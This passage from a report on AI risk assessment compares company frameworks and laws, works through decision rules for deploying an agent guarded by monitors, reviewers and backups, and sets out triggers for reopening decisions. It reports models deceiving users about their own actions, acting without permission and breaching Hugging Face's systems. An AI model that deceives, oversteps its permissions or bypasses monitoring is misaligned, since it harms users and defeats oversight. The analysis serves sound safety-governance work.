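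Jackson and colleagues also recommend choosing a model to suit the question. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold should be clearest near that threshold, while a model for choosing safeguards should accurately represent how each safeguard works. Weather forecasters average the results of several models and can weight each model by its past accuracy. Nobody has such a record for models of AI catastrophe, so when analysts use several, the disagreement between them is probably more informative than their average.

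### What companies and laws require

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases without adopting a limit on the probability of catastrophe as its deployment standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines published with that statement cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not the deployment of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

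OpenAI states its standard for accepting risk in words, not numbers. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and senior management approves or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI also defines the capability levels in words. Its *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

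InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed another kind of numerical limit. Companies would share limits on AI capabilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Perplexity is easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, but it measures capability, not risk. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

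Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it has given its overall risk ratings in words, including in 2026. In 2025, for example, it described the risk of one of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage as very low but not completely negligible. Such a rating can summarise a lot of evidence that nobody knows how to convert into a probability. But readers can interpret "very low" differently, so the rating is hard to compare with a limit or with another company's rating.

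European and American laws also leave the choice of method largely to developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what these are. The Code asks for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which companies can express quantitatively, qualitatively or as a mixture.

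California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no minimum probability for a material risk, so one developer could treat a one-in-1,000 chance as material while another ignored it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

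The table compares these rules with two from older industries.

| Rule | What it sets | Numerical probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Verbal capability levels and a verbal standard for safeguards | Absent from the standard |
| Anthropic's overall ratings | A verbal level of risk | Absent from the rating |
| EU Code of Practice | A duty to model and estimate risk | Allowed but not required |
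| California's Senate Bill 53 | Minimum numbers of casualties or dollars | Absent from the definition |
| NRC's risk limits | Limits on accident frequency, mostly compared with the mean | Used together with engineering judgement |
| NASA's limit on losing a crew | Below one in 1,000 | Required |

If AI regulators start to require probabilities, they will also have to decide who calculates them. Some participants in the 2026 workshop thought developers should build at least the basic risk models and outsiders should be able to challenge those models with independent information. The participants also warned that an organisation should not advise a developer on a model and later audit it. They favoured sharing general findings widely but giving sensitive details, such as how an attack would work, only to trusted technical bodies. Legal protection might encourage companies to report a risk before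 they know how to fix it.

### Four decision rules

Suppose the company will accept at most 0.01 permanent losses a year, or one per century. With its original inputs and two harmful attempts a year, four common rules give different answers:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must be below the limit | 0.0053 a year | Deploy |
| The 95th percentile must be below the limit | 0.014 a year | Don't deploy yet |
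| Choose the option that ranks safest | Depends on the alternatives | Choose an option, without showing that it is safe enough |
| Meet fixed requirements first, then compare the mean with the limit | 0.0025 a year once every tool is connected to both checks | Connect the tools, then deploy |

Comparing the mean with the limit suits a decision-maker who cares about the expected number of losses. The rule takes some account of uncertainty, because uncertain inputs with lopsided distributions raise the mean. But the company would accept about a 10% chance that the true rate is above its limit.

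A rule based on the 95th percentile reduces that chance to 5% and gives the company a reason to collect evidence. If an audit showed that L was very close to 0.5%, the 95th percentile would fall to about 0.007, and the agent would pass. But the choice of percentile is somewhat arbitrary, and the 90th percentile of the original estimate is almost exactly 0.01, so the company should choose a percentile before it sees the result.

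The percentile rule can be less strict than a rule based on the mean. Suppose there is a 96% chance that the yearly rate is 0.001, and a 4% chance that the analysis has missed something and the rate is 0.5. The 95th percentile is 0.001, far below the limit, but the mean is about 0.021, more than twice the limit. The percentile rule ignores the 4% chance, however high the rate would be in that case. A company worried about a serious flaw in its argument should therefore calculate the mean as well.

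Neither threshold accounts for the benefits of deployment. The mean rate is below the limit of 0.01, but at the earlier figure of $200 million per permanent loss, the expected loss is slightly more than the $1 million a year that the agent saves. A threshold may still be right when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit, since a larger profit for the company doesn't make its customers' data safer.

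Ranking options is more reliable when an error affects them all equally. Suppose the company can either add a second independent monitor or connect every tool to both checks. With the point values, the second monitor reduces the chance of permanent loss to 0.0006 per attempt, and connecting the tools reduces it to 0.001. If recovery fails twice as often as the company thinks, both figures double and the second monitor still ranks first.

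An error that affects only one option can change the ranking. The second monitor does nothing about actions that bypass the checks, so connecting the tools becomes the better choice if L is above about 1.8%. If L is 3%, the second monitor leaves a chance of 0.0016, while connecting the tools still gives 0.001. The second monitor's advantage also shrinks if it tends to miss the same actions as the first. The company should therefore test whether the ranking holds under errors that affect the options differently.

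A comparison can also be enough to reject a system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's decision not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. The model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI could see this without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But if the new model had been better, that alone would not have shown that it was safe enough, because the older one might itself have been too dangerous.

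**Fixed requirements** protect against errors in the probabilities. The company might require that every tool is connected to the monitor and the reviewer, and that at least one backup is out of the agent's reach. An inspector can check both without estimating how often anything fails. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Touzet and colleagues to use deterministic guarantees for intolerable events and probabilities for the rest. Connecting all the company's tools would also lower the 95th percentile to about 0.006, so the agent would pass under either threshold.

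The main difficulty with requirements is finding ones that engineers can guarantee. A company can cut the connection between an agent and a backup, but nobody can yet guarantee that a large language model will never attempt a harmful action. Requirements can also be wasteful when they lead to an expensive safeguard against a tiny risk, and meeting them can distract a company from hazards that no requirement covers.

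ALARP would require the company to keep reducing risk even after the mean fell below the 0.01 threshold, unless the cost of doing so was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Connecting the tools would reduce the expected loss by about $570,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 a year, the company would clearly have to do it. If it cost $600,000, the company would probably still have to do it, because the cost would only slightly exceed the benefit.

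The fourth rule is the best choice for the company. The company should connect the tools and protect a backup, then report the mean and the 95th percentile, and use rankings to decide what to improve next. If the two figures fall on opposite sides of the limit, as they do now, it should get more evidence or improve the safeguards rather than choose the more convenient figure. For a catastrophe with no measured failure rates, the probability should count for much less, and the decision should depend mostly on firm restrictions and comparisons between safeguards.

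### When new evidence should reopen a decision

A decision to deploy depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates, not only a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues suggest four triggers: the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new capability test, and the failure of a core assumption. They recommend recording each assumption with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it, so that people can quickly see which assumptions a new event affects.

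The company should reopen the decision after any change to the agent's model, tools or permissions, because the fault tree describes one configuration. It can also set numerical triggers for reopening it. The company assumed two harmful attempts a year. If that is right, the chance of five or more in a year is only about 5%, but if the true rate is six a year, the chance is about 71%. A trigger of five attempts would cause few false alarms and would usually detect a tripling of the rate within a year. To detect it sooner, the company would have to accept more false alarms.

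A single event can also push the mean rate of permanent loss above the limit. Suppose the agent's first recorded harmful attempt uses an unconnected tool, and the company restores the data from backup. Even though nobody has suffered a permanent loss, the event raises the average estimate of L from 2.7% to about 15% under the company's lognormal distribution. The mean rate of permanent loss then rises from 0.0053 to about 0.019 a year, nearly twice the limit.

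The company should switch the agent off while it investigates. Two weeks without the agent would cost about $38,000 in lost savings, while two weeks of operation at the new rate would have an expected loss of about $140,000. The calculation would be different for an agent that a hospital depended on, because switching it off could cause harm. A safety case for such an agent should include a safe way for the hospital to operate without it.

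OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 show how several kinds of evidence can reopen earlier decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some training after one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while using smaller runs to test safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, it extended monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools.

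OpenAI also introduced a useful default for urgent cases. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without this default, people under commercial pressure could keep a system running because the evidence against it was still unclear.

Good evidence should also be grounds for reopening a decision. OpenAI's proposed capability limits, for example, would change as confidence in safety techniques grew. The company might relax a restriction on its agent after a long pilot without harmful attempts, but it should require stronger evidence for this than for adding a restriction. Wrongly removing a restriction may cause permanent data loss, while wrongly keeping one loses some of the agent's benefits until the company corrects the mistake.
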